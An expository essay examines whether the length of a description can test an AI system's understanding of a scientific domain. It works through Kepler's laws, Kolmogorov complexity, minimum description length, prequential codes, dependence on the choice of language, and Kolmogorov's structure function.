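# Compression as a test of whether an AI system understands a scientific domain

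## What it means to test understanding by compression

The usual example for the idea that understanding is compression comes from astronomy. In the late sixteenth century, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent some two decades recording the positions of the planets more precisely than anyone before him. His tables showed where Mars had stood on a given night, but not much more. Johannes Kepler found three regularities in them. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and planets on larger orbits take longer to go round, by a fixed rule. With those laws and about half a dozen numbers per planet, anyone could calculate the planet's past and future positions to within a small fraction of a degree. Kepler could not explain why the laws held, but Isaac Newton later showed that they follow, very nearly,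 from his laws of motion and one law of gravitation. Those few laws also cover moons, comets, tides and falling stones.

At each step the description got shorter and, most people would say, the understanding got deeper. Many computer scientists have concluded that the two are the same thing. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) traces this idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who wrote that "comprehension is compression", to recent work on AI. The idea appeals to people who assess AI systems because there is no agreed measure of understanding, whereas the length of a description is a number, and examiners who disagree about what understanding is will still get the same number once they agree on a code. So perhaps an examiner could find out whether a system understands planetary motion, or chemistry, by measuring how short a description of the data it makes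 possible.

AI systems now produce results that their users cannot follow. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The theorem is therefore true, but as to why, "we don't even know", said the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). Nobody has yet compressed the argument into a short description. Written out, it would fill about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspects that most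 of them are unnecessary, as *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports.

People disagree about how much that matters. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind had taken the other side in September 2026, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*. He thinks that what counts as mathematical understanding changes over time, and cites the classification of finite simple groups, a proof thousands of pages long that no single mathematician can fully absorb.

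Those arguments concern whether people understand what the machines produce. Whether the machines understand it is a separate, older dispute, on which the field "remains deeply divided", according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). One sceptical argument dates from 1990, when the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. More recent evidence is mixed. The mathematician Najib Idrissi writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that he uses language models heavily and sees no reason to bar them from working on a paper's main theorem, but has seen little sign that they can sustain theory-building or decide which results a paper should be organised around.

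In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) explain why people who rely on an AI system's answers need to know whether it understands, not just how often it is right. Their example is a doctor with a puzzling patient and an AI model that scores 95% on a test of medical diagnosis. A model can reach that score by using shortcuts and superficial cues. The doctor would like to know its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what the doctor is trying to find out. So the doctor needs to know whether the model tracks the causes of disease or only the way people write about disease, which is the same as asking whether it understands.

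### What philosophers mean by understanding

Knowing a fact can be easy. A person can learn that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. According to the survey of the field in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), understanding takes more work, and its objects have parts that fit together. Even understanding a spilled cup of coffee means connecting the spill with something else, such as a knee that knocked the table. People who grasp such connections can use them to explain and predict. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and foresee how a change in one part will affect the others.

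A feeling of insight is not a reliable guide to understanding. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that each can occur without the other. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. A language model's fluent explanations can mislead in the same way, because they can give the reader a feeling of insight whether or not the model understands the subject.

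Accurate prediction is not quite enough for understanding either. Kepler could predict the motion of Mars well, but he understood less than Newton because his laws don't include mass. Suppose the Sun had twice its mass and Mars kept an orbit of the same size. Newton's theory gives the new Martian year as 687 days divided by the square root of two, or about 486 days. Someone with only Kepler's laws could not calculate this. Doubling the Sun's mass would be an intervention, a change made to a system from outside, and the ability to say what would happen under interventions is one of the most common marks of understanding in the philosophical literature.

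Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. On what Kareem Khalifa calls the received view, understanding why something happens means knowing a correct explanation of it. A standard objection is that someone may know that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid, yet not understand why it turned red, because they have no idea how acid does that. De Regt, Catherine Elgin and Alison Hills therefore count understanding as an ability, or at least as something that requires abilities that knowledge alone does not. Khalifa replies that these are ordinary abilities, which scientists already use when they test an explanation against its rivals.

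Khalifa, Lawler and Shech's introduction to *Scientific Understanding and Representation* describes a version of this dispute that matters for test design. Jaakko Kuorikoski identifies understanding with the ability to draw correct what-if inferences, regardless of what is in the person's head. Collin Rice objects that nobody could have that ability without correct mental representations. If Kuorikoski is right, enough correct answers to what-if questions show that a system understands. If understanding lies in the representations, those answers are only evidence of it, and an examiner has to consider whether the system produced them some other way. Both views call for much the same exam, though, and a criterion based on compression should agree with its results.

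### Bits, prediction and neural networks

A bit is the amount of information in one toss of a fair coin. Recording a thousand tosses takes a thousand bits, a 1 for each head and a 0 for each tail, and no code can shorten the record on average. Now suppose the coin lands heads nine times in ten. Someone who knows this can give short codes to the common sequences and long codes to the rare ones. The number of bits the best possible code uses for an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, which is about 0.15 for a head and 3.32 for a tail. Fractions of a bit are possible because one code can cover many tosses at once. The average is 0.47 bits per toss, so a thousand tosses take about 470 bits. Someone who expects tails nine times in ten needs about 3 bits per toss, three times as many as someone who assumes the coin is fair.

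A forecaster's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. Under this measure, predicting and compressing are the same activity. As the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber puts it, "whatever you can predict you can compress", because you don't need to store it separately. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a weather station that must report every hour whether it is raining. Without any knowledge of the weather's patterns, the report takes 24 symbols a day. An observer who has noticed that each cold front brings six hours of rain can send just the hour the rain began, plus any exceptions. The rule also takes some bits to write down, and theories such as Kolmogorov complexity and minimum description length have different ways of counting them.

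A neural network is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. A language model, the kind of network behind systems like Claude, takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every word or word-fragment that might come next. To train the network, a program runs it on existing text, computes the log loss on the word that did come next, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Since log loss is a number of bits, training is in effect a search for parameters that let the training text be written in fewer bits.

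The loss can fall even when a network has learned little that is general. A network trained on nineteen years of Mars positions could, with enough parameters, store them all, including the measurement errors, and score almost perfectly on them. This is memorization, or success that depends on having stored the training examples. A twentieth year kept out of training is held-out data, and a low loss on it is a sign of generalization, or good performance on data not used in training. Statisticians have used held-out data for decades to guard against overfitting, where a model fits the chance features of past data so closely that it does worse on new data.

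Testing on held-out data exposes a network that has only memorized its training data, but it doesn't show what a network that passes has learned. Babylonian astronomers predicted the movements of Mars quite well without using orbits. They looked up what the planet had done 79 years earlier, because its movements nearly repeat after that period. A network might generalize to the twentieth year by a similar method, and it would then be unable to predict how Mars would move if the Sun were heavier.

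### Three claims that often pass for one

People who connect compression with understanding may mean that understanding consists in compression (the constitution claim), that compression is a sign of understanding (the indicator claim), or that pressure to compress tends to produce understanding (the causal claim). Much of the confusion in the debate comes from switching between these claims.

Chaitin's slogan states the constitution claim, and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has worked out a careful version of it. If the claim is true, an examiner who counts the right bits is measuring understanding directly. It is also the easiest of the three claims to refute, because one clear case of compression without understanding is enough. Queloz and Beckmann propose a stenographer who makes Brahe's catalogue much shorter by rewriting it in shorthand, without anyone learning anything about the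 heavens. A defender can fairly answer that the stenographer understands Brahe's notation. But the defender then has to give up the simple slogan and say what a given compression is an understanding of.

Compression can still indicate understanding even though a stenographer can compress speech without understanding it, just as fever is a sign of infection even though heatstroke also raises body temperature. Queloz and Beckmann hold a version of this view. They think that understanding a domain means having a mental model that captures how its parts depend on one another. Such a model makes the domain more predictable, and what can be predicted need not be stored, so understanding leads to compression. Whether compression is a useful test is then largely an empirical question about how often it occurs without understanding and whether examiners can recognize those cases.

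The causal claim, that learning to predict text leads a network to understand the world, has had the most influence on how companies build AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that text is a "projection of the world", so a network trained hard enough to predict text will have to work out the world behind it. His example is a detective novel. To predict the culprit's name when the detective reveals it, the network has to have followed the plot. This may well be right, but it describes how a network could come to understand something, which gives an examiner little help in judging whether a particular network does.

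Evidence for one of these claims may also fail to support the others. A system that is given Newton's laws will compress planetary data very well, although no pressure to compress led it to those laws. This fits the indicator claim but doesn't support the causal one. If networks with lower log loss also do better in science exams, this supports the indicator claim for networks of that kind, but it neither supports nor undermines the constitution claim. Sutskever's best-known line, that "predicting the next token well means you understand the underlying reality", could express any of the three claims (a token is one of the words or word fragments mentioned above).

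### What a usable criterion needs

A test needs only the claim that compression indicates understanding, but the indicator must be reliable for the particular system and domain being tested. Any proposed criterion must therefore meet three requirements.

The compression must be measurable, which is harder than it sounds because someone has to choose the data, the code and the baseline, and decide whether the system's own size counts. The last choice can reverse the result. Kepler's laws fit on an index card, but a fairly small language model, with seven billion parameters at sixteen bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes, far more than Brahe's tables. Counting the parameters therefore means that the model has not compressed the tables at all, while ignoring them would let a lookup table pass the test. Queloz and Beckmann use the phrase "opaque understanding" for accurate predictions from vast,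 illegible models, and they put many neural networks and large climate models in that category. Anyone using compression as a criterion has to decide whether that is understanding.

It must also separate the clear cases correctly. Kepler should pass. The stenographer should fail, and so should a .zip program, which shortens text by finding repeated strings and frequent symbols. Those regularities are real, but they are features of the written record, not of the planets, which are the target domain (the part of the world the examiner wants to know about). Newton should also score higher than Kepler. On a table of planetary positions alone, his advantage is small, because Kepler's laws already account for nearly everything in it. His advantage becomes large only when the data also include moons, comets, tides and projectiles, so a badly chosen dataset can hide a major advance in physics.

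A compression test must also resist gaming. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) cites Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and gives two reasons why AI is especially prone to this problem. Generative models are optimised for output that looks satisfactory, which makes them good at exploiting the gap between a measure and the thing it measures, and the industry has a financial interest in scores it can quote. A compression score leaves plenty of room for gaming. If the test records get into the training data, the log loss on them can drop almost to nothing even if the system has learned no astronomy. Fresh, secret records would prevent this, but a system could still gain a good part of its score by learning the habits of the observatory that prints them, such as its column order and rounding, rather than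 any astronomy.

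## How the length of a description is measured

The length of a description depends on the code it is written in, so measuring compression requires choosing a code first. The most permissive choice is a general-purpose programming language such as Python, in which a description of some data is any program that prints the data and halts. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 and can be printed by a single line of code. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it is almost certainly about as long as the string itself. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones, in random order, and can be compressed to about 7,200 bits.

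### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs x and halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proposed it independently in the 1960s. The measure takes into account every regularity that a computer can exploit, including ones that people would never notice. A million digits of π look random, but a program of a few lines can print them, so their complexity is tiny.

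Most strings have no such short program. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs more than 20 bits shorter than n, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. A record of fair coin tosses would almost never shrink that much, so chance is a poor explanation for data that do. This argument works only if the person compressing the data chose the code before seeing them. Grünwald points out that anyone who has already seen the data can devise a code that writes the whole data set as a single 1.

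K(x) depends on the language, since what takes one line in Python may take ten in another language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that the complexities of any x in the two languages differ by at most c bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses Python and LISP as its example. A programmer can write a LISP interpreter in Python, which is a program that reads and runs LISP programs. Placing this interpreter in front of the shortest LISP program for x gives a Python program for x. The shortest Python program is therefore longer than the shortest LISP program by at most the length of the interpreter, and a Python interpreter written in LISP gives the opposite bound. Neither interpreter depends on x, so c can be the length of the longer one. If that length is 100,000 bits, the two complexities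 differ by at most 100,000 bits, whether x is a ten-digit number or an encyclopedia.

### Why nobody can compute it

No general method can compute K(x) for every x, as Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) prove in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* Their proof adapts a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to an Oxford librarian, G. G. Berry. The phrase "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words" has only ten words, yet it seems to define that integer. Running every program in order of length until one prints x can fail because some programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. The search can therefore get stuck on a short program that never prints anything.

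No program can calculate K for every string. Suppose one existed and was 10,000 bits long. Adding instructions to go through all strings, shortest first, and print the first one whose K exceeds a million might take another 1,000 bits, including the 20 or so needed to write the number one million. The enlarged program would be about 11,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a longer program. Writing a number n takes only about log₂ n bits, so we can replace the million with a number that exceeds the length of the enlarged program.

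K(x) can still be approached from above. A computer can run all programs side by side, a few steps of each in turn, and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. That length can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has. Mathematical proof has the same limit. Chaitin showed in 1971 that for any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and has only true axioms, there is a constant c such that no specific string can be proved within the system to have a complexity above c. Yet at every length, more than nine strings in ten have a complexity within four bits of their length. Nearly all long strings are therefore incompressible, but past a certain length, this cannot be proved within the system for any particular string.

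Compression therefore gives one-sided evidence. Producing a short description of a record and running it shows that one exists, but in general nobody can show that a record has none. If a system shortens a table of planetary positions by half, an examiner knows that the table contains at least that much regularity. If the system can't shorten the table, the examiner learns something about the system but very little about the table. A .zip program, for example, does no better on the digits of π than on random digits, even though a short program can generate the digits of π. The examiner also can't grade a system by how close it came to the shortest possible description, since nobody knows how long that is.

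Building a better compressor doesn't remove the difficulty. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a simple version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any program that predicts the next binary digit of a sequence, we can construct a sequence by always choosing the digit to which the program gives the lower probability. A short program can print this sequence, because it needs only the predictor and a few more lines. But the predictor never gives the right digit a probability above one half, so compressing the sequence with it never saves a bit, however long the sequence gets.

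### Sending the model, then the data

Statisticians avoid the problem by using codes that are less expressive than a programming language. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model M that minimizes L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data D given the model. Anyone can calculate these lengths if the code is restricted enough, but, as Grünwald says, the code will then miss some regularities altogether.

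Statisticians usually picture a two-part code as a message from a sender to a receiver, whom Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call Alice and Bob in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. Suppose Alice has timed several falling objects and recorded how far each one fell. Bob has the times and wants the distances. Before she saw the data, they agreed on a list of possible models, say all polynomials, and on a code for the coefficients. Alice picks a polynomial and sends Bob its coefficients, which he uses to calculate a distance for each time. His distances will be slightly off, so Alice also sends a correction for each, with the shortest codewords for the smallest corrections. Bob applies the corrections to get the exact distances.

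A straight line has only two coefficients but leaves large corrections. If Alice uses as many coefficients as there are points, the curve passes through every point and needs no corrections, but the coefficients take up as much room as the distances themselves. The shortest message uses a curve close to the real law, in which distance grows with the square of time. MDL therefore guards against overfitting without held-out data.

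Alice has to round the coefficients, because a real number can have infinitely many digits. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out that a two-part code isn't properly specified until the rounding precision is fixed. Extra digits lengthen the model but shorten the corrections. In well-behaved cases, the best compromise uses about ½ log₂ N bits per coefficient, where N is the number of observations, or about 5 bits for a thousand observations.

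### Why predicting and compressing are the same

An outcome with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode because a code has room for only a few short codewords. Bob receives an unbroken stream of binary digits and has to know where each codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. If Alice uses 0 as a codeword, she uses up the half of all possible streams that begin with 0. The codeword 10 uses up a quarter, and a codeword of L digits uses up a share of 2^−L. The shares can't add up to more than 1, a limit known as Kraft's inequality. Probabilities also add up to 1, so a forecaster can give each outcome a share of the streams equal to its probability. An outcome with probability 1/8 then gets a codeword of 3 digits. Conversely, any code of this kind amounts to a set of probabilities.

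Arithmetic coding encodes a whole sequence as a single number. The length of that number is close to the negative logarithm of the sequence's probability, even when the logarithm isn't a whole number of digits. The sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities that the forecaster gave to each item in turn, and logarithms turn products into sums. The length of the message is therefore the forecaster's total log loss, plus a small overhead.

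Alice therefore doesn't have to send a model at all. In a prequential code, she and Bob agree beforehand on a way of learning from data and start from the same prediction for the first item. Alice encodes the item with codewords based on that prediction, and Bob can decode it because he has made the same prediction. Both then revise their predictions in the same way, and Alice encodes the next item using the revised prediction. At the end Bob has all the data, and since he learned from the same items as Alice, he also has the same model.

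Suppose the earlier coin, which lands heads nine times in ten, produced exactly 100 tails in 1,000 tosses. Someone who knows the odds can record the tosses in 469 bits. Alice and Bob don't know the odds, so they use a rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace, which estimates the probability of tails as the number of tails so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses so far plus two. The estimate starts at one half and settles near one tenth, and the message takes 474 bits. The extra 5 bits come from having to learn the coin's bias, and stating the bias in a two-part code would take about as many. Yang and colleagues call this excess the regret and use it to measure the complexity of trained neural networks. The excess depends on the learning rule. If Alice and Bob had used the plain frequency of tails so far, then after an opening run of heads they would have given tails a probability of zero, and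 the first tail would have taken infinitely many bits to record.

In a prequential code, Alice never sends the model's parameters, so the 14 gigabytes of a small language model don't add to the length of the description. She encodes each item before the model has learned from it, so memorizing an item doesn't shorten its code. This assumes that training starts from scratch. If Alice and Bob begin with a model that a company has already trained on much of the internet, the measured length leaves out what the model learned there, including any test data it was trained on.

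The most likely model does not always give the best predictions. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, with 1/3 twice as likely to be correct. The best prediction averages the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, and gives heads a probability of 4/9. Using only the likelier hypothesis would take 1.03 bits on average to encode the next toss, slightly more than the 1 bit needed if the coin is treated as fair.

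### When the shortest description is also the most probable

MDL is closely related to Bayesian inference, in which the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D is proportional to its prior probability P(H) times P(D|H), the probability that H gives to D. After taking negative logarithms, the most probable hypothesis is the one that minimizes −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D|H). Both terms are in bits, and their sum is the length of a two-part code. Choosing a code for models therefore also means choosing a prior, in which models with shorter codewords are more probable.

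Vitányi and Li studied ideal MDL, which uses the shortest possible programs for both parts of the description and so minimizes K(H) + K(D|H). They proved that it nearly agrees with Bayesian inference if the data are typical of what the hypothesis would produce and the hypothesis is typical of the prior. The hypothesis that ideal MDL selects is then at least 2^−α times as probable as the one that Bayes's rule selects. Here α is the number of bits needed to describe the prior and the probabilities that the hypothesis gives to the data. If both are simple, α is small and the two methods choose roughly equally probable hypotheses. Every hypothesis is typical of the universal prior, which gives each one a probability of about 2^−K(H) and so favours simple hypotheses.

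Bayesian inference and ideal MDL stop agreeing when the data are untypical. Suppose a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row and we want to know whether it is fair. A fair coin would do this with probability 2^−1000, so a Bayesian who started out undecided concludes that the coin is biased. Ideal MDL cannot separate the two hypotheses, because the shortest program for the data need not use either of them, and "print a thousand heads" is a short program whether or not the coin is fair. A test based on log loss avoids this problem because it scores a system on the probabilities its own model gave to the data.

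Vitányi and Li add, admitting some overstatement, that even when the data are perfect and the true law is complex, ideal MDL can select a simpler false law and treat the difference as measurement error. That would be a reasonable mistake with Brahe's tables. The planets pull on each other, so their orbits are not exact ellipses, but his measurements were mostly too coarse for the deviations to be worth describing.

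### Six planets in two languages

This illustration uses invented languages and round numbers. Alice wants to send Bob the periods of the six planets that Kepler knew, to three significant figures. Bob already has their distances from the Sun, to four figures, as multiples of the Earth's distance. Three significant figures have 900 possible values, which take just under 10 bits to encode, and the position of the decimal point takes another 2. Listing the periods therefore takes about 12 bits each, or 72 in all.

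By Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's period in years equals the cube of its distance in these units, so the period is the distance multiplied by its square root. Suppose Alice and Bob share a small language with 32 symbols, so that each symbol takes 5 bits. The rule needs five symbols (distance, distance, square root, multiply, stop), or 25 bits. The calculated periods need rounding to three figures, so Alice adds one bit per planet to tell Bob whether to round up or down. For Mars, at a distance of 1.524, the rule gives 1.881 years, and Alice uses the bit to tell Bob to round down to 1.88. The total for six planets is 31 bits. For two planets, the law would take 27 bits and the list 24, so the law is shorter only when there are at least three planets.

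For six planets, the law saves 41 bits. If the periods had been random numbers, a code chosen beforehand would have had less than a one in two trillion chance of saving that much.

If the shared language has no symbol for a square root, Alice has to spell out a procedure for finding one, such as repeated averaging, and the law takes 16 symbols, or 80 bits. The rounding bits bring the message for six planets to 86 bits, which is longer than the list. By the MDL principle, Alice should send the list, and an examiner working in this language would conclude that the six periods contain no law worth stating. Adding Uranus and Neptune, discovered in 1781 and 1846, would make the law the shorter message.

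| Bodies | List of periods | Law, language with square roots | Law, language without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 bits | 27 bits | 82 bits |
| 3 | 36 bits | 28 bits | 83 bits |
| 6 | 72 bits | 31 bits | 86 bits |
| 8 | 96 bits | 33 bits | 88 bits |
| 1,000 | 12,000 bits | 1,025 bits | 1,080 bits |

The choice of language matters when the list of data is short. The law's length differs by the same 55 bits between the two languages however many bodies are listed, as the invariance theorem requires. For six planets, the list takes only 72 bits, so the choice of language determines whether the law is shorter than the list. People who use Kolmogorov complexity often cite the theorem to say that the choice hardly matters, and this is true for a thousand bodies, including asteroids, where the law takes about 9% of the space of the list in either language.

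### How much the choice of language matters

Critics can make the difference as large as they like by choosing the language. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to alter an ordinary language so that a very short program prints a string of the designer's choice. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that every sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. In such a language Alice could send all six periods as one symbol. The problem also affects Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every program that fits the data so far and gives the shortest ones the most weight. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) calls this dependence on language the theory's main limitation, because on finite data someone can choose a language to suit any idea of simplicity.

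The language can also favour a false law. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called an emerald "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. The hypothesis that all emeralds are green seems simpler, but only in a language that treats "green" as a basic word. The same problem can arise with planets in a language whose root symbol gives the square root of numbers up to ten and the cube root of larger ones. All six of Kepler's planets lie within ten times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so the same five symbols still give their periods correctly for 25 bits. For a planet at the distance of Uranus they give 51 years, when the real period is 84. Alice can still express the true law, but she has to build an ordinary square root first, which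 takes perhaps 80 bits, so MDL in this language would pick the wrong law on Kepler's data.

Defenders reply that more data would correct the mistake, and in this case it would. For each new body beyond Saturn, Alice would need 12 bits to list the period in full under the wrong law, but only the rounding bit under the true one. By the sixth such body, the true law would give the shorter description. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of language matters only for short sequences. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff report that Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so a text as long as *War and Peace* would have practically the same complexity in any of them.

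A few hundred bits matters little for *War and Peace*, but it is several times the size of the table of six periods, and some scientific questions come with few measurements. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the constant is that small, either. According to *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016), the constant can in practice be arbitrarily large, and the theorem doesn't show how quickly its influence fades.

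Sterkenburg presents a result that shows what the constant means. A mixture combines many predictors by giving each a weight, averaging their forecasts by weight, and raising the weights of those that do well. On any data, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any one member by at most −log₂ of that member's starting weight. For a member with a starting weight of one in a thousand, the excess is at most about 10 bits. In Solomonoff's theory the weights come from the lengths of programs, so the choice of language determines which hypotheses start with more weight. In the example above, a difference of 55 bits means that one hypothesis starts with 2^55 times the weight of the other. Data on six planets can't overcome that advantage, but data on a thousand bodies easily can.

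Neth's main argument is against relying on more data in general. The proofs that different languages eventually lead to the same predictions concern Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run. Neth shows that computable approximations to it do not always converge with one another. Defenders of relying on more data must therefore choose between guaranteed convergence and a method that a scientist or an AI system could use.

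*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* has another remedy for short data, which is to put prior knowledge in front of them. If the message opens with a large body of established science, the whole sequence is long, and an odd description language can distort the result only a little. This seems right for making good predictions, but in a test of understanding somebody has to decide what the prior knowledge includes. If it includes square roots, Kepler's third law takes about 25 bits to state, but if it includes Kepler's laws, the third law takes none, and the test no longer shows whether a system could have found it.

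Grünwald answers the charge of arbitrariness differently. He says that refined MDL gives each family of formulas a single code, whose length depends on how many distinguishable patterns the family can fit, not on how the formulas are written. His example is a pair of psychological laws that relate the strength of a stimulus, x, to how strong it feels, y. Stevens' law is y = ax^b and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b), so both have two adjustable numbers. In 2000, Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each. Stevens' law still fitted better 67% of the time. Refined MDL corrects for this by adding more to the description length for Stevens' law because it is more flexible. This works well for comparing a few well-behaved families of formulas, but Grünwald concedes that some arbitrariness returns when there are infinitely many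 to compare, as there usually are when a system is searching for a law.

The choice of code also includes the choice of variables. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. Kepler's ellipses are simple when measured from the Sun. Seen from the Earth, Mars moves backwards for a couple of months about every two years. A short formula for that motion is hard to find without first moving the origin to the Sun. A good part of the compression in Kepler's laws came from that change, which Copernicus had already made.

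An examiner who scores systems by log loss on fresh data can calculate the length of the message from each system's own probabilities, without choosing a language for stating laws. But the system's designers have made a similar choice. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some two-part codes for neural networks compress any data set as well as any other such code, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the data. Within that constant, the code for the network's parameters still determines which solutions count as simple. A system that does well on six planets may therefore have a built-in bias that happens to suit them, and the examiner would need a different kind of data to find out.

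## Telling structure from noise and from long computation

A record can need a long description even when it contains little to understand. Imagine three records of 1,000 bits each. One lists 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Another contains the first 1,000 binary digits of π. The third gives the position of Mars on 100 nights as 10-bit numbers, and the last 4 bits of each number are measurement error. Suppose that a program for π takes 200 bits, and that Kepler's laws and the particulars of Mars's orbit take 300. The shortest description of the digits of π is 200 bits long. For Mars it is 700 bits, because the description must also include the 400 bits of error. The coin tosses need the full 1,000 bits, although they contain nothing to understand.

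Kolmogorov complexity ranks the records this way because it adds the bits that describe structure to the bits that record randomness, as *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) explains. Kolmogorov looked for a way to count the two separately.

### What makes a string random

The counting argument from the previous section shows that fewer than 1 string in 1,000 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself, so the shortest program for the coin tosses is almost certainly about 1,000 bits long.

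Mathematicians use incompressibility to define randomness for a single string. Probability can't do this, because every sequence of ten fair coin tosses has the same probability, 1 in 1,024, even though 0101010101 looks less random than 1001011100. Early definitions required a random sequence to pass every statistical test. No sequence can, because for any sequence y, one of the tests is whether a sequence differs from y. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf solved the problem by allowing only tests that a computer can carry out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an infinite sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense if, for some number c, no opening stretch of it can be produced by a program more than c bits shorter than that stretch.

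### Describing the structure separately

In a talk in Tallinn in the early 1970s, Kolmogorov proposed describing a string x in two steps. The first step describes a finite set S that contains x, which takes K(S) bits. The second gives the position of x in a list of the members of S, which takes log₂|S| bits.

A biased coin is tossed 1,000 times and lands tails exactly 100 times, giving a 1,000-bit string x. The set of all 1,000-bit strings is very easy to describe, but giving x's position in it takes 1,000 bits. Describing the set of strings with exactly 100 tails takes about 10 more bits, to state the number 100, but that set has only about 2^464 members, so the position takes 464 bits. The 10 extra bits of description shorten the position by 536 bits. No further detail saves as much per bit. For example, halving the set and stating which half contains x adds one bit to the description and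 removes one bit from the position.

Kolmogorov's structure function h(α) is the fewest bits needed to give the position of a string x in a set S that contains it, when at most α bits are used to describe S. In symbols, h(α) is the minimum of log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α. For the biased coin, h falls steeply from 1,000 to 464 and then by one bit for each additional bit used to describe S. The sophistication of x is roughly the number of bits used to describe S where the steep fall ends. More exactly, it is the smallest K(S) for which x is a typical member of S, so that describing S and then giving the position of x in it takes about as few bits as the shortest program for x.

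The biased coin has a sophistication of about 10 bits, which specify its bias. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) notes that for a fair coin the description of the structure is empty, so complexity is high and sophistication low. The Mars record has a sophistication of about 300 bits, the length of the laws and the orbit, and the position encodes its measurement errors. The sophistication of π is at most about 200 bits, however many digits the record contains.

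What counts as structure can depend on what people want from the data. Vitányi and Li give the example of a painting, in which the relevant information may be the scene, the brush strokes or some finer detail. *Understanding understanding* (Jakovac, Berényi and Posfay, 2020) argues that a single picture has no best description, but a collection of pictures does, because its members have something in common. It defines understanding a collection as finding coordinates that are each either the same for every member or evenly random. A small example in the paper is the collection 001, 010, 100 and 111. Each digit is 1 half the time, and knowing one digit tells you nothing about another, so the digits look like coin tosses. But every member has an odd number of 1s. If one coordinate records whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and the other two are the first two digits, then the first coordinate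 is fixed, the other two are random, and each string takes 2 bits instead of 3.

No general method can compute sophistication. As with K(x), a computer can approach the length of the best two-part description from above by searching for ever shorter ones. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, this search also implicitly finds the sets that fit the data best, although no procedure can approach the quality of the fit in the same steady way.

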